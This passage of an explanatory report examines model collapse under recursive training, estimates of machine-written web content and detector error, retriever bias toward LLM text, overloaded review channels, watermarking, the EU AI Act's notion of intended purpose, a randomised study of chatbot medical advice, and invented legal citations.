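A loss of 1.82 corresponds to a perplexity of about 6, and 2.91 to about 18. Under accumulation, the model improved slightly, but it also had more data to learn from. The researchers therefore ran the version in the second row, which used equally large datasets without the old data. That version still got worse, so dataset size alone doesn't explain the difference.

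Results were more mixed for other kinds of model. Under accumulation, the performance of a model that generates the shapes of molecules stayed roughly constant. An image generator trained on photographs of faces kept getting worse, though much more slowly than under replacement, which left it producing a single face. With accumulation, its faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but it seemed to stop generating glasses and accessories. This looks like early collapse, in which rare details disappear first.

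Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with a linear model, in which each output is a weighted sum of d inputs plus random noise of variance σ². The first model estimates the weights from T real examples, and its expected test error is

E₁ = σ²d / (T − d − 1).

It then generates T new outputs with fresh noise, and the next model estimates the weights from those. The error of the nth model is

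- **Replacement:** Eₙ = n × E₁
- **Accumulation:** Eₙ = (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × E₁, which stays below (π²/6) × E₁, or about 1.64 × E₁.

After ten generations, replacement has multiplied the error by 10 and accumulation by 1.55. After a hundred, the figures are 100 and 1.63.

Under replacement, each model keeps all of the previous model's error and adds the same amount of new noise. Because the noise is independent each time, the squared errors add, and after n rounds the squared error is n times what one round produces. Under accumulation, the ith batch makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives, so its noise moves the weights by only 1/i as much and adds only 1/i² as much to the squared error. Each contribution persists, because the data later models generate carries it forward, but the contributions shrink fast enough that their total stays below a fixed limit.

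Suppose a developer discards the old data but generates i times as much for the ith model. The noise then adds 1/i, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows slowly but without limit, reaching about 2.9 after ten generations and 5.2 after a hundred. The limit therefore depends on keeping the old data.

The proof assumes that there are at least two more examples than input variables, that these variables are uncorrelated and equally spread out, that every generation reuses the same input values and adds a batch of the same size, and that the original data is kept. Its most important assumption is that the true relationship is linear, so the model can represent it exactly. This leaves finite samples as the only one of the three sources of error. If every model made the same systematic mistake, adding more of their output wouldn't average it out.

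The 1.64 is a multiple of E₁, and ten times as many real examples would reduce the error to less than a tenth of E₁. After ten generations of accumulation, the error is instead 1.55 times E₁, which is more than fifteen times as high. Accumulation keeps the error from growing without limit, but the extra data don't reduce it.

### When more data stop helping

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, ask whether a model keeps improving with more data if a fixed share of those data is synthetic. In their simplest case, also a linear model, the test error is approximately

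σ²d/n + p²c²,

where n is now the total number of examples, p is the share of synthetic data, and c² measures how far the synthetic data depart from the real relationship. The left-hand term is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as the dataset grows. The right-hand term doesn't contain n, so it sets a floor that no amount of data can lower unless the synthetic share also falls.

The paper correctly warns that a synthetic share of 1% can be enough for this, but the effect can be small. If σ² and c² both equal 1, a 1% share gives a floor of 0.0001, which is smaller than ordinary sampling error until the dataset has 10,000 examples for each input. Beyond that point the floor dominates, and even infinite data could at most halve the total error. With a 10% share, the floor is a hundred times higher and dominates much sooner.

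The formula depends on c² staying the same as the data grow, so it would not apply if the generated data became steadily more accurate. Dohmatob and colleagues count any data whose distribution differs from the real one as synthetic, so the formula applies equally to systematic human errors. This definition is close to McGraw's broad use of "pollution".

Their experiments only partly support the theory. With images of handwritten digits, gains from more data slowed and eventually stopped as the synthetic share grew. With GPT-2 models and children's stories, moderate shares delayed the gains, and the researchers expected them to stop or become very slow later. When the data was purely synthetic, larger language models did better than smaller ones on small datasets but worse on very large ones.

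In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) had already described collapse as a change in scaling laws, the regular patterns by which models improve as developers add data and computing power.

This result doesn't contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, because the error of a model trained on accumulated data can have both the upper limit they found and the lower limit found here.

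### Eight meanings of one term

In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Three concern overall error: a catastrophic rise, any rise compared with real data, or growth without limit. Four concern the shape of the output: a loss of variety, a loss of rare cases, the loss or blurring of whole categories, or the appearance of things that real data would never contain. The last is a change in how much a model gains from more data.

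Some apparent disagreements come from different definitions of collapse. In a 2023 study, Alemohammad and colleagues found that an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph that the model had avoided collapse, because the error had stopped rising. The table applies both tests to the main results.

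| Result | Does error grow without limit? | Is it worse than with real data alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, data replaced | Yes | Yes |
| Linear model, data accumulated | No | Yes |
| Linear model, fixed share of flawed data | No | Yes |
| OPT-125m, data replaced | No sign of it | Yes |
| Alemohammad's image generator, data accumulated | No sign of it | Yes |

Definitions can shift within a paper too. In the bell-curve theorem, Shumailov and colleagues prove both that the variance disappears and that the fitted curve moves ever further from the original. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the distance grows because the centre of the curve takes a random step at each refit and nothing pulls it back, not because the variance is lost. Preventing this would mean fixing the drift as well as the loss of rare cases.

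Schaeffer and colleagues argue that replacement experiments don't resemble what AI companies do, because earlier data remains available after a model is trained. Meta's training sets grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3, and developers have become better at filtering. They conclude that a catastrophic rise in error is unlikely. Two of them, Schaeffer and Koyejo, also worked on the accumulation paper, so this isn't independent support for it.

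Schaeffer and colleagues also estimate how long total collapse would take. In the simple loop where a model copies frequencies, the expected number of generations is proportional to the size of the dataset times its entropy, a measure of variety. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing anything. This seems a good answer to fears of total collapse but a poor guide to early losses, because a fact that appears on only three web pages gets little protection from the quadrillion tokens about other things. They expect future models to lose some rare data, though they say it is unclear how much or how fast, and they warn that minority groups may suffer most.

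McGraw's claim that content becomes "even more wrong" on each pass is therefore true when new data replaces the old. When data accumulates instead, the linear model still gets slightly worse each time, but by a shrinking amount.

### Models that learn from one another

The web is more complex than a loop with one model because many models learn from one another's output. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent this as a network, with an arrow from each source to each model that learns from it. A source is stable if it is real data or a model that nobody retrains. They count a model as collapsed if its error grows without limit relative to the error of a model trained on the same amount of real data.

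Whether a model collapses depends on which models and data it learns from, directly or indirectly. Suppose three models keep learning from each other and receive no real data after the start. Their errors build up, as under replacement, and all three collapse. A fourth model that learns from real data and from one of the three also collapses, even if most of its data are real, because the other model's error grows without limit and so does any fixed fraction of it. A regular supply of real data to any one of the three would keep all four from collapsing.

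A model can also learn entirely from synthetic data without collapsing, as long as the data come from models with access to a stable source. This is consistent with distillation, a common practice in which a small model learns from the output of a large one.

Wu and colleagues prove this for linear regression and a broader family of statistical estimators. They assume that training goes on forever, that each source always supplies at least a minimum share of a model's data, and that the amount of data per round grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Fully closed groups are probably rare on the open web, because nearly any large collection of text includes some written by people. They may be more likely where real data are hard to get. Hospitals, for example, sometimes use synthetic patient records to protect privacy.

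Other recent papers give less reason for optimism about small amounts of real data. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that adding a small, fixed share isn't enough, and its own analysis finds that more human data is needed than earlier work implied. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) studies image-style generators that receive a fixed share of fresh real data in every generation. It identifies four sources of error in training and sampling, and finds that one of them, truncation, is enough on its own to make the output drift from the real data.

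In theory, learning from generated data doesn't always lead to decay. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* predicts that successive learners can settle on a stable, structured dataset. This prediction comes from a linear model, which, according to the paper, needs to be extended to nonlinear networks.

### Why selected synthetic data can help

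AI developers use synthetic data on purpose and often get better models from it. TinyStories, which served as the "real" data in the accumulation experiments, was written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These improvements are compatible with model collapse because developers rarely use synthetic data unchecked.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a loop in which a verifier, which may be a person or a better model, accepts or rejects each generated example before the next model learns from it. In the paper's linear model, the verifier has its own estimate of the right answer and accepts any example close enough to that estimate.

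Filtering reduces random error by removing examples that are far off, but it can also pull the model towards the verifier's own mistakes. The model improves at first if the verifier is good enough compared with the model's starting point. In the long run, it converges on the verifier's estimate. A stricter verifier changes how fast this happens but not where the model ends up.

In one experiment, Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. The digits degraded badly without a verifier, but with one they became sharp and looked comparable to those from a generator trained on all 60,000 images in the collection. The verifier must have supplied information about digits that the 500 images lacked.

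The theory assumes that the truth lies within the range the verifier accepts as plausible. It also assumes a convenient arrangement of inputs, which the researchers expect not to matter much. A verifier for open-ended text is unlikely to behave so simply, but the general lesson is plausible. If a developer has a chatbot generate thousands of answers about drug interactions and trains the next model on those that agree with a reliable drug database, that model will probably be more accurate. But if the database wrongly lists two medicines as safe together, every round will keep the wrong answer and discard the right one.

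Unselected output, by contrast, gives the next model only what the old model had learned, plus the old model's errors and some new noise. Checking output against a database, with a mathematical proof or by testing code adds information from outside the loop. In the formula of Dohmatob and colleagues, a good check lowers c² and therefore the floor.

Selection can also reduce variety. Yi and colleagues describe theoretical work by Ferbach and others in which repeatedly choosing the highest-scoring outputs leads a model to produce only those. A filter that scores typical answers higher would therefore speed up the loss of rare ones. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites another 2026 finding that biased selection can accelerate collapse. It also examines a related danger, that an automatic screening step might discard relevant variables before anyone trains the final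 model.

Some problems can pass through a filter. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes experiments on "subliminal learning", in which a model that preferred owls generated data unrelated to owls. A second model trained on these data also came to prefer owls, even after the researchers had filtered the data for proper format. This happened only when both models derived from the same original model.

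Filtering is also much easier for data that a developer has generated than for data collected from the web. The developer knows where the generated examples came from and can check whether each one suits its purpose. Web pages usually have no label showing whether a model wrote them. *SynthSentry* (2026), which presents a method for detecting synthetic text in training data, says that earlier experiments on collapse offer no procedure for judging an unlabelled collection. People select what they publish and may leave out a chatbot's most obvious mistakes, but they are less likely to catch a fluent but false sentence about two medicines.

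## How far has machine-made content spread, and what does it damage?

Web pages are rarely labelled as machine-made, so researchers estimate how many contain machine-made text by using detectors, programs that score how closely a text resembles language model output. Recent estimates range from a tenth to about a third of pages, depending on which pages the researchers count and how they account for the detector's mistakes. These figures measure exposure. Any damage depends on whether the text enters training data, appears in the documents that search engines and chatbots retrieve, or reaches people who believe and repeat it.

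### Web pages

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much of the text for training language models. The pages came from 71 snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026, and each had at least 500 characters of main text. The researchers estimate that about 24% of such pages in the last snapshot contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

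Machine-made text appears on an estimated 29.5% of .com pages but only about 6% of .edu and .gov pages, and on 32.8% of English-only pages but 17.0% of pages with no English. Visokay and colleagues also ranked sites by how many well-linked sites link to them. The share was 11.6% among top sites such as WordPress.org and the European Union's. It was 27.5% in the lowest tier, which holds 90% of all sites and includes small businesses and personal pages. Someone who followed links at random would visit the top sites far out of proportion to their number, and would find machine-made text on roughly a fifth of pages at most.

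*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, used the same archive and got a much lower figure. The researchers drew 10,000 English-language pages from each snapshot since January 2021, and their detector flagged 10% of the July 2026 sample. It flagged 35% of pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, though only 10 to 15% of pages carry a date.

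*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) also reports a figure of 35%, the approximate share of new English-language websites classified as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. The researchers sampled newly published sites from the Internet Archive for each month from August 2022 to May 2025 and ran the longest paragraph of each page through Pangram v3, a commercial detector. The match with Pew's figure is weaker corroboration than it appears, because Pew's covers everything dated since ChatGPT's release and this one covers only the newest sites.

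Visokay and colleagues cite work by the company Graphite in which the machine-made share of new English articles levelled off between early 2025 and early 2026. If new pages keep the same mix and replace old ones at a steady rate, the machine-made share of the whole web should rise more and more slowly, yet Visokay and colleagues find that it rose faster. Pages other than articles may explain the difference, or people may be using chatbots to rewrite existing pages.

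### How far a raw share can mislead

A detector flags some human pages by mistake and misses some machine-made ones. Let f be the share of human pages it flags, s the share of machine-made pages it catches, and q the share of all pages it flags. The true share p then follows from

q = ps + (1 − p)f, so p = (q − f) / (s − f).

Visokay and colleagues measured the false-positive rate, f, on web pages from before 2022, when language models had written almost nothing on the web. They had set their main detector, Open Pangram, to flag 1% of human text in a benchmark. On the old web pages, it flagged 4.5% of those written only in English and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. In one check it flagged 1,593 of 20,100 old pages, or 8%, and a newer commercial detector from the same developer confirmed none of those flags. Site templates seem to cause many of the false positives.

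For English text, s was about 0.725. Suppose the detector flags 30% of the pages in two groups:

| Pages | Human pages wrongly flagged | Raw share | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 4.5% | 30% | 37.5% |
| English and another language | 28.5% | 30% | 3.4% |

The same raw share is too low for one group and almost nine times too high for the other. On English-only pages, false positives and false negatives cancel out when the true share is about 14%. The raw figure is too high when the true share is below that and too low when it is above. Some researchers, including a team that studied Wikipedia articles, subtract only the false positives and present the result as a minimum.

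The 24% estimate comes from a more elaborate version of this correction, with error rates that vary by language, length and type of site. Its 95% interval, 22.9 to 24.4%, looks too narrow. Open Pangram caught between 66% and 100% of machine-made text, depending on the English benchmark. In the example above, that variation alone could put the corrected English figure anywhere from 27% to 41%, and no labelled sample of recent web pages exists to narrow the range. Visokay and colleagues added a second detector, Binoculars, but it was barely better than chance on real web pages, so the estimate depends mostly on Open Pangram.

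Pew also used Open Pangram, so the gap between 10% and 32.8% of English pages is surprising. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* gives a false-positive rate of around 1% in its methodology. With that rate and the same s, Pew's 10% becomes 12.6%, so correcting for detector errors explains little of the gap. The choice of pages may explain more. About 42% of the archive's captures have too little usable text for Visokay and colleagues to count. If Pew's sample had the same proportion and the detector flagged none of those pages, the corrected share among the rest would be about 22%. That is still well below 32.8%, but closer to the 28% that results from adding mixed-language pages to the English group. Pew also used a different threshold, chosen to match the results of a commercial detector.

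Both teams found that the share of machine-made content is rising, and that it is highest on .com and lowest on .edu and .gov. These findings are more reliable than any single percentage.

### Scientific papers, newspapers and forums

Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, examined arXiv, a server where researchers post papers, often before peer review. They took up to 500 computer science papers a month from 2020 to 2025 and analysed the titles and abstracts with two methods. The Alpha method estimates the machine-written share of a group of papers from the adjectives they use. Pangram classifies papers one at a time, and Elazar and Antoniak ran it on 100 papers a month to save money.

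| Method | Review papers, 2025 | Other papers, 2025 | False positives on 2020–2022 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, corrected | 28.2% | 18.9% | 13.1% of reviews, 1.9% of others |
| Pangram | 43.3% | 23.3% | None found |

Without a correction, Alpha would have made reviews look far more machine-written than other papers even before chatbots existed, presumably because certain adjectives are more common in reviews anyway. The two methods' results for reviews in 2025 still differ by 15 points. Abstracts are also easy to hand to a chatbot, so some of these authors may have written the rest of the paper themselves, although a smaller check on full texts gave consistent results.

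Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers in summer 2025, which found AI use in about 9%, mostly in small local outlets. AI use on forums is harder to measure because detectors are unreliable on short posts. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites an estimate of 2.5% for 982,000 Reddit posts between January 2022 and July 2024. That period began almost a year before ChatGPT's release, so the share was probably higher by the end.

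### What enters the training data

Dolezal and colleagues argue that the 35% figure turns model collapse from a theoretical risk into an "empirical concern". The figure does show that a developer who collects new web text will collect a lot of model output. But the experiments on recursive training found that the amount of harm depends on whether the developer keeps older data and how it selects new data.

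Machine-made pages are more alike and more cheerful than other pages, so a model trained on them would learn from a narrower and more cheerful range of text. Using a standard score for similarity in meaning, Dolezal and colleagues found an average of 0.070 between machine-made pages and 0.053 between the rest. The machine-made pages also scored about twice as high for positive sentiment. Part of the difference could come from what people use chatbots to write. If many of these pages are advertisements, they would be alike and cheerful whoever wrote them.

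None of this shows that accidental pollution has made any model in public use worse. Newer models keep doing better on most tests, but that doesn't prove pollution is harmless. Developers change many things at once between models, including the amount of data, the filtering and the later stages of training, so a new model can be better than the old one and still worse than it would have been with cleaner data. Tests of coding or mathematics would also miss lost knowledge of a rare side effect that only a few web pages mention.

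Secrecy prevents outsiders from settling the question. If a new model's answers no longer include the side effect, outsiders can't tell whether polluted pages crowded it out, a filter removed it, or the model was too small to retain it. Dolezal and colleagues expect the later stages of training to escape the problem because those stages mostly use data made for the purpose. The later training could therefore hide damage from the earlier stage. A fair test would train two otherwise identical models, one on a recent crawl and one on the same crawl with the machine-made pages replaced by human ones, and compare how accurately they answer questions about rare facts.

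### What search engines and chatbots retrieve

Pollution can also affect a model that nobody retrains. Chatbots that search documents before answering often use a dense retriever. It converts the question and each document into lists of numbers, then ranks the documents by how close their numbers are to the question's. Several earlier studies found that these retrievers favour machine-written text over human-written text with the same meaning.

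Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, asked where this preference comes from. They used collections in which the language model Llama 2 had rewritten every human passage without changing its meaning, and put both versions into one pool. The table shows how often two retrievers ranked the human or machine version of the right passage first for 7,830 test questions. "Relevance training" means training on questions paired with passages that answer them, mainly from MS MARCO, a large collection.

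| Retriever | Human version first | Machine version first |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever, before relevance training | 23.5% | 19.6% |
| Contriever, after | 25.9% | 32.5% |
| E5, before relevance training | 33.2% | 19.7% |
| E5, after | 26.1% | 35.1% |

Both retrievers favoured human text before training and machine text after it. But on a smaller collection of scientific claims, the untrained E5 put the machine version first for 20.3% of queries and the human version first for 5.3%. Xion and Nejdl conclude that the bias comes from training and is not built into dense retrievers.

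Some of their evidence is weaker than the results in these rows. When they trained E5 on MS MARCO themselves, it favoured machine text but ranked a correct passage first for only 24.5% of the questions, down from 53%. A retriever that has become so much worse is a poor guide to the retrievers companies use.

Researchers disagree about why training has this effect. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) attributes the bias to retrievers favoring predictable text, which language models tend to produce. Xion and Nejdl tested this explanation by measuring how predictable each passage was to the retriever itself, and found that predictability matched relevance about as often as chance. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) instead attributes the bias to the training examples, in which passages that answer the question tend to share surface features unrelated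 to the answer. A retriever learns to favor those features, which machine-written text also has.

Xion and Nejdl measured rankings, not chatbot answers, but their numbers allow a rough estimate of how the bias affects errors. When Contriever ranked a right passage first, that passage was the machine version 45% of the time before training and 56% after. Suppose 5% of the machine versions had picked up an error in rewriting and the human versions had none. The share of top passages with an error would then rise from 2.3% to 2.8%, an increase of about a fifth. The number of copies could matter much more. If ten sites publish a chatbot's false claim about two medicines and one site has the correct version, even an unbiased retriever may return mostly false pages.

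A feedback loop is also possible in search. Xion and Nejdl trained retrievers on machine-written passages, and the retrievers became strongly biased toward such passages. A search company that trained on a polluted collection could therefore make its results more polluted.

### What people read and cite

In the web samples, months with more machine-made text did not have a significantly higher rate of false statements. The correlation between the two was slightly negative, at −0.19. Most of the US adults whom Dolezal and colleagues surveyed nevertheless believed that AI was exposing them to more false information online. With 33 monthly samples, a correlation has to exceed about 0.34 to be significant, so the analysis could have missed a modest effect. But the result is evidence against a dramatic rise in errors, and people were already publishing many false statements before chatbots.

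We also learn little from an average about how a particular error spreads. *Identifying and Mitigating the Security Risks of Generative AI* (Barrett, Boyd and colleagues, 2024), a report on a 2023 workshop at Google, reproduces an answer in which a model named a nonexistent paper as the most cited work in economics. The paper's supposed authors, title words, year and journal are all typical of much-cited economics papers, so the citation looked right. A reader who checked only whether the journal was real would have missed the error.

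Once someone copies a reference invented by a chatbot into a published essay or blog post, the next person who searches for the title will find that page. A chatbot's retriever or a company collecting training data may find it too. Later readers can't see the conversation that produced the reference. The first step, copying from the chatbot, is well documented, since lawyers have put invented cases from chatbots into court filings. The reference can then spread without AI, because people often cite works they have not read.

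The figures for review papers are more worrying than those for research papers in general, because newcomers use reviews to learn a field and later authors often cite a review instead of the studies it summarises. An invented reference or a wrong summary in a review can therefore reach many people who never look at the original studies.

### Overloaded channels

Machine-made text can do damage even when nobody believes it, because someone has to read it. Writing an answer, a paper or a job application used to take hours, which limited how many people sent. A chatbot removes most of that effort for the sender, but the recipient still has to judge the result.

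In 2022, users of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, posted so many model-generated answers that the volunteer moderators could not keep up, and the site temporarily banned such answers. Barrett and colleagues call this early case a denial-of-service attack. But users who paste in a chatbot's answers hoping to help someone are not attacking the site, and thousands of them can overwhelm it without meaning to.

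arXiv faced a similar problem. On October 31, 2025 it stopped accepting review, survey and position papers in computer science unless they had already been published elsewhere. It blamed a rise in machine-written reviews, which its volunteer moderators had to process, but gave no figures. Elazar and Antoniak found that reviews did have a higher machine-written share, yet there were almost six times as many machine-written papers of other kinds, which the rule leaves alone. By their estimates, between 57% and 72% of the computer science reviews posted in 2025 were not machine-written, so the rule would mostly have turned away people's own work. It also falls unevenly. The field of Computers and Society could lose half its papers, and computer vision only 3%.

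In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) coded 499 publicly reported incidents and had to add a type of harm missing from the earlier lists they reviewed, "overburdening ecosystems". They also warn that incident databases record single events and tend to miss harms that build up gradually.

Overload can build up quickly once submissions exceed what reviewers can handle. A volunteer who maintains a piece of software might be able to check 20 bug reports a day. The volunteer can easily keep up with 15 a day, but at 30 the backlog grows by ten a day and reaches 300 within a month, and a report of a serious flaw waits in the same queue as the worthless ones. The same would happen to a magazine editor or a recruiter. Closing submissions or charging a fee protects the reviewer but also shuts out newcomers with something worth sending.

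### Filters, labels and archives

A developer could run a detector over its training data and delete whatever it flags. With the error rates that Visokay and colleagues measured, this would reduce the machine-made share of English-only pages from 33% to about 12%, but also delete 4.5% of the human pages. For pages that mix English with another language, the share would fall from 20% to 9%, but more than a quarter of the human pages would be deleted. In other languages, Open Pangram caught only 36% of machine-made text in tests, so most of it would stay in the data.

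Detector errors that are tolerable in a filter can be serious when the detector is used to judge one person. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of the story as AI-generated. The author denies using AI, and it isn't possible to tell who is right from a detector's score.

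Watermarking marks text as a model produces it. Barrett and colleagues describe the basic idea as slightly altering the probabilities of the next word so that a checker can recognise the pattern later. In one common design, a secret rule marks half of all tokens as favoured at each step, and the model picks favoured tokens a little more often. In 200 tokens of human text, about 100 will be favoured, give or take 7, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for 130. But in a 20-token comment, 13 favoured tokens instead of 10 could easily be due to chance.

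Critics point out that paraphrasing can remove a watermark, and Dolezal and colleagues call watermarking easily circumvented. This is a serious weakness against fraudsters but matters less for accidental pollution, because a shop owner who puts a chatbot's text on a website has no reason to hide its origin. Coverage is a larger problem, since a watermark helps only if the companies behind most models use one and let others check for it, and anyone who runs an open model can leave it out. Ordinary editing may also weaken the watermark.

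Dolezal and colleagues would rather verify human work, using signed records of origin like those of C2PA, a technical standard for attaching a tamper-evident history to a file. They also want search engines to favour text verified as human. A signature can show who published a text and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the signer wrote it, because anyone can sign a chatbot's answer. Nor does a signature make the text true. A signed page from a medical regulator is valuable mainly because readers have reason to trust the regulator.

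Developers can avoid having to detect machine-made text by using older archives. Visokay and colleagues used 71 Common Crawl snapshots and treat the machine-made share as negligible in the 30 that date from before 2022. A developer who keeps this older text has a supply of human writing that later machine-made content cannot affect. But it includes nothing written after 2021, so for a medicine approved since then, the developer has to use newer pages and find another way to check them.

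## What goes wrong when a system is used for a purpose it was not designed for?

Even a model trained on flawless data may cause harm if people use it for a task nobody prepared it for. The clinic in the earlier examples did this when it offered patients a general-purpose chatbot for diagnosis. Calling this improper use implies that the chatbot also has a proper use, which is hard to define for a general-purpose system.

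### Intended purpose in law

Under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, many duties depend on what a system is for. In the Act, a provider is a company that develops a system and markets it under its own name, and a deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its work. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, defines the intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use. The provider's instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation determine this purpose, so a company can't advertise one use and claim to have intended another.

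"Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. It doesn't require bad intent. A student who asks a homework assistant about chest pain is misusing it in this sense.

Both definitions depend on what the provider has written, whether or not anyone has tested it. If a company advertises a chatbot for diagnosis but has never tested it on patients, diagnosis is still its intended purpose in law. Patients are in no less danger than if the company had never mentioned diagnosis.

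The Act defines general-purpose systems by their capability to serve a variety of purposes. If a provider describes its chatbot as an assistant for almost anything, hardly any use falls outside the intended purpose. The Act also defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so such a chatbot has no particular standard to meet. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank report, likewise finds that the purpose of general-purpose systems and agents can be harder to discern.

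For safety, it is more useful to ask whether anyone has tested the system on this job, with these users and in this setting.

### Why a new job causes failures

The inputs may differ from those in the tests. Suppose a chatbot gives wrong answers to 2% of questions about one medicine and 20% of questions about several medicines taken together. If 5% of the test questions are about several medicines, the measured error rate is 2.9%. At a clinic for elderly patients where half the questions are about several medicines, the same chatbot's error rate is 11%.

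The test may also have measured something other than the job the system is used for. A medical exam question includes the relevant facts and only requires the right answer, but a patient may not know which facts are relevant, and has to understand the answer and act on it.

A new setting may lack the safeguards of the old one. A hospital might use a model to draft prescriptions because the hospital's software checks each dose and a pharmacist reviews the result. Someone at home who asks the same model for a dose has neither safeguard.

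Finally, there may be nobody with the expertise to check the output. A bilingual translator can correct a machine translation, but a tourist who speaks only one of the languages can't. People often turn to a chatbot because they lack expertise, so those who most want help tend to be the least able to check the output.

### A randomised study of medical advice

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help ordinary people decide what to do about symptoms. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each person up to two of ten medical scenarios. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions.

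The researchers randomly assigned the participants to four groups. Three groups each used a chatbot based on a different model: GPT-4o, Llama 3, or Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

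| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using these models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group chose a course of action about as well as the chatbot users did, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did.

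The transcripts help explain the gap. The models' replies to participants included a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, compared with an average of 95% when the models were given the whole scenario. Users often left out necessary information. The opening message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16.

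Even when a relevant condition came up in the conversation, many users didn't include it in their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions users finally listed, 38.7% were correct, so they chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

The models also made mistakes of their own. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

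The usual tests did not predict these results. Bean and colleagues selected 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. When they replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real participants. How well the simulated patients did on a scenario did not predict how well people would do on it.

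The study used models from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical benchmarks, but they don't know whether users would benefit. The participants weren't ill and received £2.25 each, so they may have tried less hard than a worried patient would. There was no significant difference between the groups in the care they chose, so the study doesn't show that chatbots led people to choose worse care. But it shows that a model's score when tested alone can be a very poor guide to what people achieve with it.

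Many people already ask chatbots about health. Bean and colleagues cite surveys in which one in six American adults did so at least once a month. A provider can hardly call this use unforeseeable, whatever it writes in its terms.

### Is a word predictor unsuited to medicine?

The objection on which McGraw and Farrow agreed is more basic: language models only predict words, and medicine isn't word prediction.

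The argument holds only if a system trained to predict words can't become good at anything else. This is doubtful, because predicting text well can require knowledge of its subject. A model that has to continue a case report after a list of symptoms will do better if it has learned which diseases cause them. Knowing what a model was trained to do is therefore not enough to determine what it can do.

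Bean and colleagues' results count against the premise too. Doctors wrote new scenarios for the study, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers, yet they named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. Patients need good advice, whether or not the model that gives it understands medicine.

The same models chose the best course of action only 56% of the time, so the results don't show that they were ready to advise patients either. Better models may not be enough, because even an excellent diagnostician may go wrong if a patient leaves out a key symptom. Doctors deal with this by interviewing patients, a skill that exam questions don't test.

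Expertise doesn't guarantee that people will use a system well. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model diagnosed only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. Radiologists showed a similar pattern with an AI system for chest X-rays. Involving an expert therefore helps only if the expert can tell when to follow the system.

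McGraw also complained to Farrow that people are going to "apply LLMs to do everything". That complaint is more convincing than the argument from word prediction. Training rewards likely text, which is a reason not to assume that an answer is true, but finding out whether the system suits a particular job requires testing.

### Invented authorities in court

Lawyers and people representing themselves in court have asked chatbots for precedents and submitted cases that don't exist. Drafting is a normal use of a chatbot, but using one as a source of law is different because a precedent has to be real, not just plausible.

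Since 2025, Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, has kept a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, along with a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the number of cases at about 712 at the end of 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had identified 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026.

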